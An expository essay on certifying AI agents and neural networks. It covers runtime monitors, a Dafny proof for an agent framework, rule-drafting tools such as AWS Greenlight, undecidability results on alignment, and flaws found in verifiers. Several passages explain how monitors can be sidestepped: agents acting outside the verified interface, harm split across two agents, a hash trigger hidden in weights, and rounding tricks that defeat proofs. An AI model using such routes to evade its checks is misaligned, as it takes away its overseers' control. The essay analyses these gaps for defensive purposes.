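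Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in the following years that a monitor can enforce more if it can also suppress and insert actions. Suppose the shop requires that either both a payout and its entry in the accounts happen or neither does. If the agent does one and then stops, it has broken the requirement. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't repair this, but one that can also suppress and insert actions can hold back the first action until the agent requests the second, then carry out both together. If the agent never requests the second, neither happens.

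A monitor can edit only actions that can wait or that it can perform itself. It can delay a bank transfer or add a standard receipt, but it can't insert a correct medical diagnosis. Physical actions are harder still because some, such as mixing two chemicals, can't be undone. The protocol in *Safe-SDL* therefore reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and tests the result against the safety limits before it lets the robot act.

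### A proof about an agent framework

A monitor is useful only if the agent can't get around it, which depends on the agent framework, the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Moon and Varshney's *Containment Verification* (May 2026) presents a proof for PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework. To their knowledge, it is the first deductive verification of an agent framework.

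They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In the Dafny code, the language model is a method with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. Dafny knows nothing about which value comes back, so it has to prove the policy for all of them. The proof therefore covers a confused model, a hostile one and one far more capable than any that exists. The interface has four types of action, and the policy sets three limits:

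- The agent can read a file only inside its workspace folder.
- It can call a tool only if the tool is on an approved list.
- It can take another step only while it is under a set maximum.

Moon and Varshney write such a policy as a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′). Here *s* is the state before the step, *a* is the action the model requests, *e* is the event the framework lets out into the world, and *s*′ is the state afterwards. If the framework refuses an action, *e* is an event with no effect. The theorem guarantees that Π holds at every step of every run, provided that Dafny can prove two claims:

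1. A simplified model of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions.
2. A detailed model of the framework *refines* the simplified one. The two start in matching states. For every step of the detailed model, the simplified model has a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching next state. If the simplified step obeys the policy, so does the detailed one.

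This is enough because, for any run of the detailed model, claim 2 lets us build a run of the simplified model step by step, using the same actions. The simplified run obeys the policy by claim 1, so the detailed run also obeys it, again by claim 2.

Dafny then compiles the verified code into Python. The guarantee applies to this generated code, so a company that installs the ordinary version of PocketFlow doesn't get it.

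Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications and proofs. They ran their pipeline four times on two example agents, and Dafny checked each path through the framework in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny would reject a wrong proof but not a worthless specification, so the pipeline withholds the framework's code from the model that drafts the policy, which might otherwise just describe what the code already does. The pipeline also damages each proof and requires Dafny to reject the damaged version.

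These checks all missed one fault, a safety condition that is trivially true. When Moon and Varshney gave the model the code for comparison, it detected that the policy template didn't fit one of the agents and left the relevant field empty, which produced such a condition. The refund query with swapped bounds had the same defect.

The trusted base includes the policy, the definitions that match states and events between the two models, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the code that turns the model's text into an `Action`. It also includes the assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. If the agent can also open a network connection directly, the theorem does not cover what the agent sends over it. The theorem also does not cover operating system bugs or hardware faults. Moon and Varshney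 therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts access to files and the network.

This assumption is easy to break by accident. GitLab, which hosts software projects, runs its coding agents in a sandbox that needs certain system permissions. If those permissions are missing, the agent still runs, but without protection, and the only sign is a warning in the log. GitLab has added a setting that makes such jobs fail, but says it still can't guarantee complete isolation for projects that supply their own system image. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents reached systems outside their intended boundary.

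The guarantee also weakens as the interface allows more actions. If one of the permitted tools is a general command line, the proof shows only that the agent acts by running commands, which can do almost anything. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which are hard to use without a command line.

### Letting a language model draft the rules

PocketFlow's policy fits in three lines, but a mortgage lender may have thousands of rules to follow. Several systems therefore use a language model to help write the rules.

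AgentSpec (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, is a small language for such rules. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, have the model reconsider or carry out a different action. Its developers tested it on three kinds of agent, first with rules of their own and then with rules that OpenAI's model o1 generated:

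| Type of agent | Developers' rules | Rules generated by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | Prevented over 90% of unsafe runs | Identified 87.26% of risky code |
| Controls a robot | Prevented all hazardous actions | 95.56% precision, 70.96% recall |
| Drives a car | Full compliance with the tested traffic laws | Prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

In the robot tests, nearly all of the alarms from the generated rules were justified, but the rules missed about 29% of the hazards. AgentSpec does not prove that a rule does what its author wanted.

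VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof that the program checking an agent's actions meets formal conditions. A language model writes both the program and the conditions from a safety request, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets them. If the proof fails, the model tries again. The finished program then checks each action before the agent takes it. VeriGuard and AgentSpec used different tests, so their reported figures can't be used to judge which is safer. Someone still has to judge whether the conditions express what the user asked for. Moon and Varshney point out that neither system verifies the framework around it, so an agent might have some way to act without triggering the check.

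AWS launched Greenlight, its commercial service of this type, as a preview on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes how it works:

1. Greenlight denies access to all tools and network destinations, and the team chooses which ones to allow.
2. A language model drafts rules from material that the team selects, such as written procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls.
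3. Automated reasoning flags rules that conflict and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls a proposed change would block, and decides whether to accept it.
5. Greenlight sends the approved rules to AWS's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, which checks each tool call and blocks violations.
6. The team can later supply records of the agent's activity, from which Greenlight proposes changes for approval.

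According to AWS's documentation, the gateway evaluates every action that passes through it, and does so outside the agent's code, so enforcement doesn't depend on how the agent works. The claim is well founded because it relies on the same principle as the refund check.

Other claims about Greenlight go too far. ITWeb quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". But a language model drafts the rules in step 2, and it can misinterpret a procedure in a way that no solver would detect. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* reports a more careful claim from Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president responsible for AI services, that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that an organisation has specified and modelled. There doesn't appear to be an independent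 test of Greenlight yet, so the evidence that it works as described comes from AWS.

Enforcement on tool calls can't make an agent act. In an interview for *A ‘Doctor Strange' moment for AI?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Bice suggested that an airline could give its agent the rule "never leave a passenger stranded", and that if a mathematical check finds no counterexample, no passenger can be stranded. A gateway can refuse to cancel a seat until the passenger has a new one, which is a safety property. But if a storm cancels the flight and the agent does nothing, it has made no forbidden call, and the passenger is still stranded.

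Garman also presented Greenlight as an answer to small errors that add up over a thousand steps. Blocking helps only with errors that break a rule, and an agent whose wrong step is blocked still hasn't finished the task.

### When permitted actions do harm

A refund of $480 to someone who lied about the damage is within every limit the shop has set. Actions that contain free text are harder to control, because a rule can restrict who receives an email, but it is hard to write one that checks whether the email is true. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their method for this reason. *Safe-SDL* calls the corresponding problem in laboratories the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", where a correctly written command can still specify dangerous reaction conditions or put the steps in the wrong order.

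Individually harmless actions can also cause harm together, as with the five $400 refunds on one order. An agent that can read the payroll and send email can leak everyone's salary, although it may need both abilities for its work. "No email to outsiders after reading the payroll" is a safety property, so a monitor that records earlier actions can enforce it. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) introduced such rules in August, with a new policy language called Dogwood and limits on how often an agent can make requests. Strands Box also checks what an agent has already done before it allows the next command, according to Zorz's *Strands Box* (2026).

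A solver can search combinations of tools only for outcomes that somebody has defined as bad, and there are far too many combinations to review by hand. With 50 tools, there are 2,450 ordered pairs of different tools and 117,600 ordered triples. The harm can also be split between two agents, as when one summarises the payroll in a shared folder and the other emails the summary. A monitor that tracks each agent separately will not detect this. AWS plans to add multi-agent support to Greenlight. Approved services create a similar gap because, as GitLab notes, an agent that takes over a service can reach everything the service can.

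The company can respond with stricter rules, but these make the agent less useful, as Expansión's *Limitar los agentes de IA los haría inservibles, pero darles libertad completa* (2026) points out. Suppose each action has a 2% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, and a task takes 50 actions. Only about 36% of tasks will finish without interruption. If a person has to review each blocked action, the company loses part of the saving it bought the agent for.

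A company in this position will probably loosen its rules one exception at a time, each reasonable on its own. Drafting rules from logs carries a related risk, because the logs include past mistakes. If staff have been refunding a regular customer without checking the order, a rule inferred from their records may permit that. As with the patterns that Daikon finds, somebody should check these rules before the gateway enforces them.

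The strictest rules probably belong on actions that nobody can undo. The shop could let its agent pay $20 refunds freely up to a daily total, which caps how much it can lose in a day. The shop could hold every refund above $200 until a staff member has read the complaint.

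## Which behaviours can no method certify?

The shop's checks let through a $480 refund to a customer who lied about the damage, because nobody has formally defined "the customer is lying". A missing definition is one reason a behaviour can be impossible to certify. Another is undecidability, where no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the behaviour. A third is size, where an algorithm exists but would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. People who say AI "can't be verified" often mix up these reasons, which affect different components and call for different responses.

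### Rice's theorem

Suppose a supplier offers the shop a tool that reads any program and decides whether it can ever pay out $501. The shop takes an arbitrary program *p*, which has no access to the bank, and builds this one around it:

```
run p
pay $501
```

The new program pays $501 if *p* finishes, and never reaches its second line if *p* runs for ever. The tool's answer about the new program therefore also settles whether *p* finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applies the algorithm to its own text, then loops for ever if the algorithm predicts that it will finish, and finishes at once otherwise. The prediction would be wrong either way, so the supplier's tool can't exist.

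*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction but replaces the payment with a procedure that harms humans. It concludes that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it will harm anyone.

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. Let φₓ be the function that program *x* computes, and let *P* be a property that some of these functions have and others lack. Then no algorithm decides membership of the set

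$$\{x : \varphi_x \in P\}$$

To prove it, assume that a program that never finishes on any input lacks *P* (if it has *P*, use the opposite property instead). Pick any program *q* that has *P*. Given *p*, build a new program that runs *p* and then runs *q* on the new program's input. If *p* finishes, the new program computes the same function as *q*, so it has *P*. If *p* never finishes, neither does the new program, whatever its input, so it lacks *P*. An algorithm that decided *P* would again decide whether *p* finishes.

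Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on the computed function alone. For example, it doesn't cover "finishes within 1,000 steps when it gets no input", which depends on a program's speed and which anyone can decide by running the program for 1,000 steps. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) argues against Alfonseca and colleagues that the theorem therefore can't settle in general whether a machine has a given trait. This limit doesn't affect the argument against the supplier's tool, which didn't use the theorem.

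More importantly, the theorem applies only to methods that must give the right answer for every program. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as the written refund component.

### From a fixed network to an agent

A network with fixed weights and a bounded input can't run an arbitrary program *p*, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops. If the input has *L* bits, running the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs answers any question about its outputs. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, call this case decidable though intractable.

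*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether some text produces a given result in a transformer that reads a text and returns a single result. The question is undecidable if the text can have any length and the numbers inside the transformer can grow more precise as the text gets longer. It becomes decidable if every number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware, but the worst cases remain extremely hard.

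*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows how hard certification can be for a simplified type of transformer. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can grow in length like 2 to the power 2ᴺ, where *N* measures the transformer's size. For *N* = 10, this is already about 10³⁰⁸. No test would ever find a text that long, but no customer could type one either, and a shop that rejects complaints of more than 1,000 tokens can ignore the possibility.

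An agent is different because it can loop and store intermediate results. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, connected the language model Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory. Simple software repeatedly fetched a prompt from the memory, passed it to the model and stored the values from the model's reply. With 15 instruction prompts and no change to the weights, this system simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

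*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed-precision transformer can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, but that an agent built from such transformers, a memory and simple tools can simulate any Turing machine. A model running in a loop can also do this without separate memory or tools if it reads its own growing output a small piece at a time, using the text as memory. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) gives a construction of this kind with 2,027 rules.

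A customer could therefore send the shop's agent the message "run this program and, when it finishes, request a refund of $501". No algorithm can decide, for every such message, whether an agent with unlimited memory will make the request.

Real agents have finite memory, so the question about them is decidable in principle. But a machine with one megabit of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, too many to check one by one.

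### 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts

If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

A computer testing 10¹⁸ prompts per second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵ by now.

That rules out trying every prompt, but verifiers routinely prove properties of larger sets. In the robustness tests on CIFAR-10, an image has 3,072 colour values, and an ε of 2/255 lets each value take up to five brightness levels, which allows up to about 10²¹⁴⁷ versions of the image. α,β-CROWN computes bounds that cover many versions at once, so it could prove for most of the test images that the narrower network classifies every version correctly.

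Sometimes a single step of the calculation is enough to guarantee a limit on the output. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that should output a probability. If its last operation clips every number to the range from 0 to 1, the output is in that range for every input, whatever the rest of the network does. Similarly, if the refund network ends by taking the smaller of its result and $500, no complaint of any length can produce a payout above $500.

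When there are too many cases to check one by one, a proof is out of reach if the answer depends on details that follow no usable pattern. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) illustrates this with chess in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Working backwards from the final positions would determine the best move in every position, but there are roughly 10⁴⁴ positions and no known shortcut that makes this feasible.

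Cryptography can make certification harder. Suppose a dishonest programmer makes the refund component pay $501 whenever the complaint's SHA-256 fingerprint equals one particular number. SHA-256 turns any text into one of about 10⁷⁷ numbers in a way that looks random, so roughly 10³⁹³ of the 100-token prompts should trigger the payment, but no known method can find one. Someone reading written code would notice the rule, but in principle a programmer could build the same calculation into a network's weights, where nobody would see it. A verifier would then find neither a proof that refunds stay within $500 nor a counterexample. Capping the final output at $500 would still make the component safe, because the proof for the cap doesn't depend on which prompts trigger the rule.

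### Properties without a formula

Truthfulness has no such final step, and a faster computer wouldn't help to certify that a reply is true, that it is harmless or that its advice is good. The reply "your parcel has shipped" can be false on Monday and true on Tuesday, even in answer to the same question, because its truth depends on where the parcel is. Whether a reply is harmful can depend on the reader. Knowing the fatal dose of a drug helps a nurse avoid an overdose but could help a poisoner cause one. Competent people often disagree about what advice is good, for instance about whether to pay off a mortgage early.

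A proof can address only a formal stand-in for the intended behaviour. The shop could require that every statement about an order match the order database, and a program could enforce this if the agent had to make such statements in a fixed format. But if the warehouse scans a parcel and then leaves it on a shelf, the agent will tell the customer something false without breaking the rule. The rule also permits "your parcel has shipped" when the parcel is on its way to the wrong address.

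Fox distinguishes between agreeing on what people want from machines and stating it precisely enough for a machine, and quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that anything precise is remote from what we normally think. Fox suggests that machines might instead learn what people want, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed, so that nobody would have to write the specification. But the result would be another learned component, and checking it would raise the same question of what its output should be.

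The undecidability proofs assume that someone has already defined which behaviour is harmful or unacceptable. Alfonseca and colleagues give their programs an explicit operation that harms humans. Melo and colleagues assume a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable.

### Is alignment undecidable?

Melo and colleagues define an AI model as aligned if such a judge accepts its output for every input. They prove that no verifier can decide this for arbitrary models. Their informal version correctly applies Turing's argument to a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the model produces an unacceptable output for at least one input, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it produces only acceptable outputs.

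Melo and colleagues stress that the result depends on the word "arbitrary". Alfonseca and colleagues argue more broadly that verifying restricted classes of programs can't help to contain a superintelligence, because its programs would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm) and would take the state of the world as input. The theorem doesn't imply this. The refund rules could be written in a Turing-complete language too, and their proof would still take a few lines. The PocketFlow proof would also cover a superintelligent model, as long as that model could act only through the framework. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, and the same objection applies.

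### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues respond to their own result with a proposal for building systems whose alignment is decidable:

1. Start with parts that provably have the desired property, and combine them only through operations that provably preserve it.
2. Force the system to stop, for example with a counter that ends the run after a set number of steps.
3. Pass each output to the judge. If the judge rejects it, return a default output that the judge is known to accept.

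Stopping is necessary for the third step, since the judge can't assess an output that never arrives. But it matters what kind of stopping the designer guarantees. Consider this program:

```
read n
run p for at most n steps
if p has finished then pay $501 else pay $0
```

It halts for every number *n*, but it pays $501 for some *n* if and only if *p* eventually finishes, so deciding whether it can ever pay $501 is still impossible. Halting makes such questions decidable only if a single step limit applies to all inputs, because the program can then read only a limited amount of input. The counter in the proposal provides such a limit.

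Decidable questions can still take too long to answer. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the space to be checked near 2⁸⁰ possibilities, which would take two weeks to check at a billion billion checks per second. A 100-token prompt has about 2¹⁵⁶¹ possibilities, so a language model could be verified within this limit only by proofs that exploit structure rather than check every possibility.

The first step is also harder than it seems, because many properties don't survive when components are combined. Halting does, since network layers that each finish in a fixed time still do so when stacked. But two components that each pay at most $500 can together pay $1,000, so running both isn't a permitted operation for a $500 payment limit.

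The judge filter is the most useful part of the proposal, and it resembles the runtime monitors that already guard agents' tool calls. It works for any model that halts and requires no proof about the model. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write the judge, that default outputs make the system less useful, and that a judge assessing one output at a time doesn't cover an agent that produces many. The filter also needs a default that is acceptable in every situation. Refusing is a safe default for a refund request, but a caller may die if an emergency line answers "I can't help with that".

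Gumbau Mezquita objects that halting moves the difficulty without removing it. He accepts that exhaustive search can decide a property of one fixed finite system, but certifying that property for all possible finite configurations is again undecidable, by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem. He argues that a system that rewrites itself needs this broader guarantee because nobody knows which configuration comes next. He also proves, under stated conditions, that no algorithm can decide for every system whether its next change will preserve safety. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

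The theorems are plausible applications of known results, but the conclusion is too strong. If the shop retrains its refund network every month and always applies the $500 cap to the network's output, the network's behaviour keeps changing and one proof covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita would count the cap as a restriction on how the system can change, and he treats this kind of containment as a sacrifice of generality, but here the shop loses nothing it wanted. A system that could rewrite its own cap would need a new proof before each change to it.

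### A verifier may refuse

All these impossibility results concern verifiers that must classify every component correctly. A sound but incomplete verifier avoids this requirement by rejecting any component it can't prove meets its specification. Sälzer and colleagues note that their result doesn't rule out such incomplete methods.

The verifier can't prove that the troublesome model containing it is aligned, so it refuses to certify the model. The model treats this refusal as a negative verdict and produces only acceptable outputs. The verifier has then rejected a harmless model, but it hasn't certified a dangerous one. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, anyone deciding whether a machine is harmful must accept a small positive error rate. If the verifier may refuse, all of those errors can be unnecessary rejections.

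The number of useful components a verifier rejects matters in practice, since nobody needs a model designed to contradict its verifier. There is no figure for this in computability theory, so someone has to measure it for each combination of component, property and verifier. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless. The method for GPT-2 was too cautious on half of its test texts. Developers can reduce the number of useful components rejected by leaving out features that a solver can't handle, as Cedar's designers did, or by supplying a proof with each new program.

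When a requirement is about meaning, rejecting every output that can't be verified may leave the product able to do little. A filter that passes only statements it can match to the order database would let the shop's agent report a delivery date, but would block it from explaining how to repair a torn seam, even if the explanation were right.

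## Why do certificates turn out to be wrong?

A sound verifier never approves an unsafe component, though it may reject a safe one. Researchers prove on paper that a method is sound, but the certificate comes from a program that implements the method, and that program can have bugs. Even a correct proof may not apply to the component that runs, because the hardware rounds its numbers, the code around it is unverified, or someone has replaced the weights.

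### Testing verifiers against known answers

False proofs are hard to notice because a verifier that reports "proved" usually supplies nothing to check, whereas one that reports a violation also supplies an input that anyone can run through the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes how the competition handles disagreements between two tools. The tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample, or the other tool's proof counts as correct. The 2026 competition kept this rule.

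This rule can reward a tool that proves nothing. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches around the most extreme ones, and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Such results are "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description. Even so, Ladner and colleagues credit it with 204 proofs in the 2026 main track and record only two penalties. On a benchmark of image generators, it received credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. On a vision transformer benchmark, ACT also earned the full 100 points for 200 claimed proofs, while α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the same properties and got 61.5 points.

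Benchmarks with known answers make false proofs easier to detect. For SAT ReLU, the benchmark that turns logic puzzles into networks, Edoardo Manino generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without, so he knew the right verdict for each in advance. The puzzles are also sensitive to rounding errors, because a solution must bring both of the network's outputs exactly to the limit of what they can reach. A verifier whose bounds are too tight by one part in a million can therefore exclude a real solution and report a false proof.

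SoundnessBench plants counterexamples in networks trained for the purpose. Xingjian Zhou and colleagues described the method in 2024 in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*:

1. Pick an input and a second point within the permitted distance of it. The second point will be the counterexample.
2. Train the network to misclassify that point.
3. During the same training, keep attacking the network with methods such as PGD, and train it to classify correctly every other point that the attacks find.

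The finished network looks robust when attacked, but its designers know an input that breaks it. In 2026, such inputs stayed hidden from SuperSimple, which relies on PGD for its counterexamples. It found none in the benchmark's 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 produced these penalties:

| Tool | Penalties | Where most of them occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | safeNLP (661) |
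| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 10 | Distorted images of digits (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators (2) |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no penalties. The penalty counts include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as unsound results. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, an error that wouldn't lead anyone to trust an unsafe network.

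In 2026, the organisers didn't use the known answers for scoring, although they plan to explore this. A false proof on SoundnessBench could therefore earn points if no other tool found the planted counterexample.

Developers can also test a verifier by checking the bounds it computes internally. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the observed values with those bounds. A single value outside its bounds proves that the verifier has a bug, but this method can only expose bugs that the chosen samples trigger.

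### Rounding

A malicious programmer can exploit the difference between the exact numbers in most proofs and the rounded ones in deployed networks. Suppose someone adds this term to the refund network's payout:

$$501 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - s), \qquad s = 2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

Suppose a payout model is given an extra term that adds $501 to every payout if *s* = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, and nothing if it comes out as 1. In exact arithmetic, *s* is 1, so a proof that payouts stay within $500 still succeeds. In single precision, a processor that adds from left to right rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴ and gets *s* = 0, so every customer receives an extra $501. A processor that cancels the two large numbers first gets *s* = 1. Whether the same weights keep payouts within the limit can therefore depend on the machine that runs them.

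Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to them. Rounding each bound outwards doesn't solve this problem. It stops the verifier's own rounding from making the bound too tight, which protects a proof about the network in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network may compute something else. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness, but as of 2026 they limit the claim to ordinary processors, and much of the computation for large networks runs on graphics processors.

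*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) proposes verifying the network's program code instead, including its rounding. The code is written in plain C, which can fix the order of the additions. The paper evaluates eight general software verifiers on its benchmark of 912 problems. The largest network in the benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, compared with 138 million in VGG-16.

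### When a proof and a counterexample are both accepted

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that exceeded the specification's limits by up to a small fixed tolerance. Suppose a network outputs a payout equal to the customer's request, requests can't exceed $500, and the claim is that payouts can't either. The claim is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, a request for $500.00005 counts as permitted and leads to a payout above $500. One tool could prove the claim while another "refuted" it, and both answers could be valid under the rules.

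For 2026, the organisers changed the rules so that a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly. They then run the input through the standard software, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, on an ordinary processor. If the output breaks the property, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 points. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample can't be used against any tool's proof.

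The strict check on inputs stops a tolerance from enlarging the set of permitted inputs and turning a true property into a false one. Two contradictory answers can still both earn points, but only if the output is within 0.0001 of a violation. The strict check may also explain some of the penalties on safeNLP, because a counterexample often lies on the edge of the permitted box, and rounding one of its coordinates can push it outside.

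Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run has rounding errors of its own. A proof that is correct for real numbers can therefore be rejected because of a counterexample that arises only from rounding on the processor used. The penalty would be fair for a company that deploys the network on the same processor and software, since the violation would occur in practice. But if a company uses different hardware, neither the proof nor the counterexample establishes what will happen very close to the limit.

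### Correct proofs about incomplete systems

The best evidence on failures outside the proof comes from ordinary software. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, which examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each of these coordinates data across several computers and has a machine-checked proof. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results:

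- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the operating system.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools. In one case, a crash of the prover could lead to an incorrect program being reported as verified.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs, none of them in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered. The bugs were in other parts that users also depended on and that the proofs assumed were correct. A testing toolkit aimed at these assumptions could detect 13 of the bugs automatically, so a team with a finished proof should probably test its assumptions first.

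Tests of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program, showed a similar pattern. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs across all the compilers. CompCert's early problems included errors in a front end that the proof didn't cover. In another case, CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction's 16-bit field can't hold a number that large. The formal description of the processor had omitted this limit. After repairs, testing that used about six years of processor time found no further case of CompCert producing wrong code. No other compiler in the study matched this result.

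Vancomycert, the antibiotic controller, has a gap of this type between its two proofs. The network property contains exponentials that the specification language can't express exactly. Sirman and colleagues therefore calculate approximations elsewhere and enter them on the command line. Each approximation has to err on the side that overestimates the drug's concentration, which depends on whether the body absorbs the drug faster than it eliminates it. In their notation, the concentration after a dose *D* is

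$$C = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\,\big(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\big)$$

where *k*ₐ is the rate of absorption, *k*ₑ the rate of elimination and *V*_d the patient's blood volume. If *k*ₐ is larger, both factors are positive, so the second one must be rounded up. The paper states that both are negative in this case and rounds it down, which slightly underestimates the concentration. This may be only a slip in the text, and with accurate approximations the effect would be tiny. But the neural network verifier just receives the numbers, so it would not detect that someone had rounded them the wrong way.

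AI assistance makes proofs easier to produce but does not remove these gaps. In the 2026 PocketFlow project, for example, language models wrote a safety condition that was trivially true, and the verifier accepted it.

### When the certified component changes

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. Its navigation software came from Ariane 4 and converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had left this conversion unprotected because they concluded that the number would always fit if the rocket followed Ariane 4's trajectory. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster, and the number overflowed. The engineers had relied on an informal argument, but a machine-checked proof that assumed Ariane 4's trajectory would not have applied to Ariane 5 either.

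A certificate can also lapse when retraining changes the network's weights, or when it runs on a new processor or software library, which may change the rounding. A versioned certificate therefore records digital fingerprints of the weights and the specification, along with the version of the verifier, the software and hardware that run the network, and the operating conditions. If a fingerprint no longer matches, a program can withdraw the certificate. This would not have saved Ariane 5, which reused code from Ariane 4 unchanged on a different rocket. Catching a change in operating conditions requires checking the proof's assumptions while the system runs.

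Versioning is more useful if it also shows which parts of a proof survive a change. *AutoAssumption* (Sadalski, Guo et al., 2026) presents a system in which AI agents turned 89 published machine-learning algorithms into proofs with explicit assumptions. One group of algorithms speeds up a large language model by letting a smaller model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks. For many of these, the main claim is that the output has exactly the same distribution as it would without the smaller model. SVIP, one of these algorithms, drops the assumption that every draft has the same length. The proof graph shows that only the claim about efficiency depends on this assumption, so the claim about the output still holds.

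The system checks by fingerprint that it has the version of the code that produced the published scores. When an assumption changes, it edits only the statements that depend on it, and the proof checker Lean has to accept the new proof. But an AI agent writes the mathematical definitions from the code, and Lean can't check whether they match the code. A coverage test ensures that every line of the algorithm's logic has a counterpart in the proof, but not that the counterpart is accurate.

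This approach helps less with neural networks. Retraining usually changes nearly all the weights, and most of the bounds in a proof depend on many of them. The shop would have to repeat the proof or show that the new network stays close to the old one.

### Proofs that a second program can check

The best remedy for bugs in a verifier is to have it output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For a ReLU network, the proof can list the cases from branch and bound, with a short contradiction for each. Take the hand-worked network whose output *y* is the distance between two inputs from 0 to 1, with the claim *y* ≤ 1.5. In the case *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂, the output is *x*₁ − *x*₂, so a violation would have to satisfy

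$$x_1 \le 1, \qquad -x_2 \le 0, \qquad 1.5 < x_1 - x_2$$

Adding the three inequalities gives 1.5 < 1, which is impossible. The verifier only has to record that each inequality is used once. In larger networks, it records a multiplier for each inequality. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker multiplies, adds, and confirms that the cases cover every possibility. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding inside the verifier no longer matters.

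Omri Isac and colleagues added this kind of proof to the verifier Marabou in 2022. Proofs can become very long, because a hard problem may need thousands of cases. The user still has to trust the checker, the program that reads the network file, and the specification. A checked proof about real numbers also doesn't cover rounding in the deployed network. VNN-COMP's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

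### Vibecheck

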